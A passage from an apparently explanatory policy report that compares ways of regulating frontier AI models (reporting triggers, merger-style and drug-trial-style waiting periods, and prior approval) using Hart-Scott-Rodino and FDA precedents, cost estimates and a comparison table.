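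Foreign competition also affects how much harm prior approval can prevent. If a developer in another country releases an equally dangerous model a week later, stopping the American one prevents only a week of harm. Sacks made this argument in his complaint about Kimi K3. The argument is weaker if a week gives defenders time to fix their software, or if other countries adopt similar rules.

The method is also unreliable for the largest risks. Valuing eight billion lives at $13 million each gives about $104 quadrillion. If a dangerous model had a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected harm would be $104 trillion, ten times what the skeptic requires. People who take that possibility seriously will favor prior approval under almost any other assumptions. Critics can fairly reply that the same reasoning would justify nearly any precaution, and that the result depends on a probability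 nobody can check.

### Filings that start a clock

An option between a trigger and a license is to require a developer to file and wait for a set period, then let it proceed unless the authority intervenes. The United States uses such rules for mergers and for the first tests of a new drug on people.

Before 1976, the government often had to sue to stop a merger after the two companies had already combined. When El Paso Natural Gas bought a competing pipeline company in 1957, undoing the purchase took 17 years. To address this problem, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made companies report large deals in advance and, in most cases, wait 30 days before completing them. The basic size threshold was $50 million in 2001. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has adjusted it every year since 2005 in line with economic growth, and it reached $126.4 million in 2025.

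If the authorities stay silent for 30 days, the companies can complete the deal. If the authorities have concerns, they can make a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them. In fiscal year 2022, companies reported 3,152 deals and the authorities made second requests in 47 cases, or about 1.5%. To block a deal, the government must still persuade a judge. It can also sue after the wait ends, but that is difficult. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued over the purchase in 2020 and lost in 2025.

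An AI authority could copy the notice and the 30-day period fairly easily. Its staff would need to pick out quickly the filings that deserved an investigation, probably many more than 1.5%, because only the strongest models would be above the threshold. The authority would also need trial lawyers and expert witnesses. Giving judges a standard would be harder, because courts have a century of decisions on when a merger harms competition but none on when a language model is too dangerous to release. A second request can also lead to an investigation that lasts most of a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

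The yearly adjustment would also be hard to copy. Economic growth is a sensible index for merger size, but no single index suits a compute threshold, which lawmakers have reasons both to raise and to lower. A badly chosen threshold can do damage in merger control too. The economist Thomas Wollmann found that after Congress raised the threshold in 2001, investigations of deals newly exempt from reporting fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that range rose sharply.

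Drug trials may also start after 30 days without an official response, but the rule for them gives the authority more power. The FDA can stop a trial with a "clinical hold" without going to court. The grounds set out in its regulations include an unreasonable risk to the volunteers and too little information to judge the risk. The FDA must explain the hold in writing, and once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to respond. FDA researchers who studied 1,410 applications from 2013 found that the agency had put 125 of them, about 9%, on hold.

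The drug rule and merger law both let a company proceed if the authority says nothing, but they differ when the evidence is inconclusive. The FDA can put a trial on hold because the company has not provided enough evidence, whereas the government generally loses a merger case if it can't convince the judge. AI tests will often be inconclusive, so this difference could decide many cases.

A version for AI could treat each wider use of a model like a new stage of a drug trial. The developer might file before letting most of its own staff use the model, before giving it to outside partners, and before releasing it to the public. The authority would need published grounds for a hold and enough reviewers to read every file within 30 days. If each of 42 models took two reviewers two weeks at each of three stages, the reviews would take 504 person-weeks a year, or about 11 full-time reviewers. The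 authority would need more reviewers in practice, because companies often release competing models within days of each other.

Thirty days is too short for the authority to run its own trial with novices, so the developer would have to include trial results in its filing. But a developer that filed its security plan a month before training would lose no time to the first wait, and it could work on safeguards during later ones.

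Frances Kelsey delayed thalidomide at the FDA by restarting the review deadline, and an official could misuse the same power to delay a company the White House disliked. A law could limit the number of restarts and allow a fast appeal, but this might make it harder for a reviewer with sound safety concerns to delay approval.

OpenAI's blueprint also sets a deadline for evaluations, but it doesn't let CAISI extend it. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests allowing a time-limited extension. Merger law and the drug-trial rule both give authorities some way to extend the wait.

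The break-even example shows why a waiting period could appeal to people who reject a full license. Suppose a waiting period costs $50 million more per model than a trigger with a stop power and catches an additional 10 percentage points of dangerous models. The added cost is justified if catching a dangerous model prevents more than $50 billion in harm. Moving from the waiting period to full approval costs another $150 million per model and catches another 10 percentage points, so the harm prevented must exceed $150 billion to justify that step. If the expected harm were $100 billion, replacing the trigger with full approval would produce no net gain, while replacing it with the waiting period would gain an average of $50 million per model.

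### The options side by side

The ratings below assume a competent authority and honest filings. "Hosted" models run on the developer's servers.

| Option | Speed | Information gained | Power to prevent harm | Room for abuse | Staff needed | Dependence on a well-set threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting trigger | No wait | Plans, security, incidents | None directly | Very little | Few | Moderate: a low figure costs little |
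| Evaluation trigger | Time for tests | The same, plus test results | Low: the developer decides | Little | Some testers or auditors | Moderate |
| Trigger with a stop power | No wait unless ordered | The same as evaluation | High for hosted models, low for published weights | High unless the law limits orders | Experts and lawyers on call | Moderate |
| Waiting period, merger model | 30 days, longer if investigated | Filing, then documents on request | Medium: a judge must agree | Moderate | Sorting staff, investigators, trial lawyers | Fairly high |
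| Waiting period, drug-trial model | 30 days per stage, longer if held | A full file at each stage | High if reviewers keep up | Fairly high: repeated holds | Reviewers for every filing | Fairly high |
| Approval before release | Weeks to months | Full evidence from the developer | High after release, none before | High unless standards are public | Many reviewers | High |
| Approval before training | Weeks to months before work starts | Plans, and tests of earlier models | Highest, but on the weakest evidence | Highest | Many reviewers and inspectors | Very high |

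A threshold that is too high misses dangerous models under every option in the table, but one that is too low does far more damage under prior approval than under a reporting trigger. With a reporting trigger, an extra 50 harmless models would mean 50 more notices to read. Requiring approval for the same 50 models, at $200 million each, would cost society $10 billion and lengthen the queue for the dangerous ones.

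Combining the options would also change the ratings. A law could require notice from every developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, impose a waiting period only on models that score high on tests for dangerous capabilities, and require approval before anyone publishes the weights of such a model. Most developers would then face no wait, and reviewers could concentrate on a few cases. But a developer could avoid both the wait and the approval by getting a low score, so the authority would have to choose the testers.
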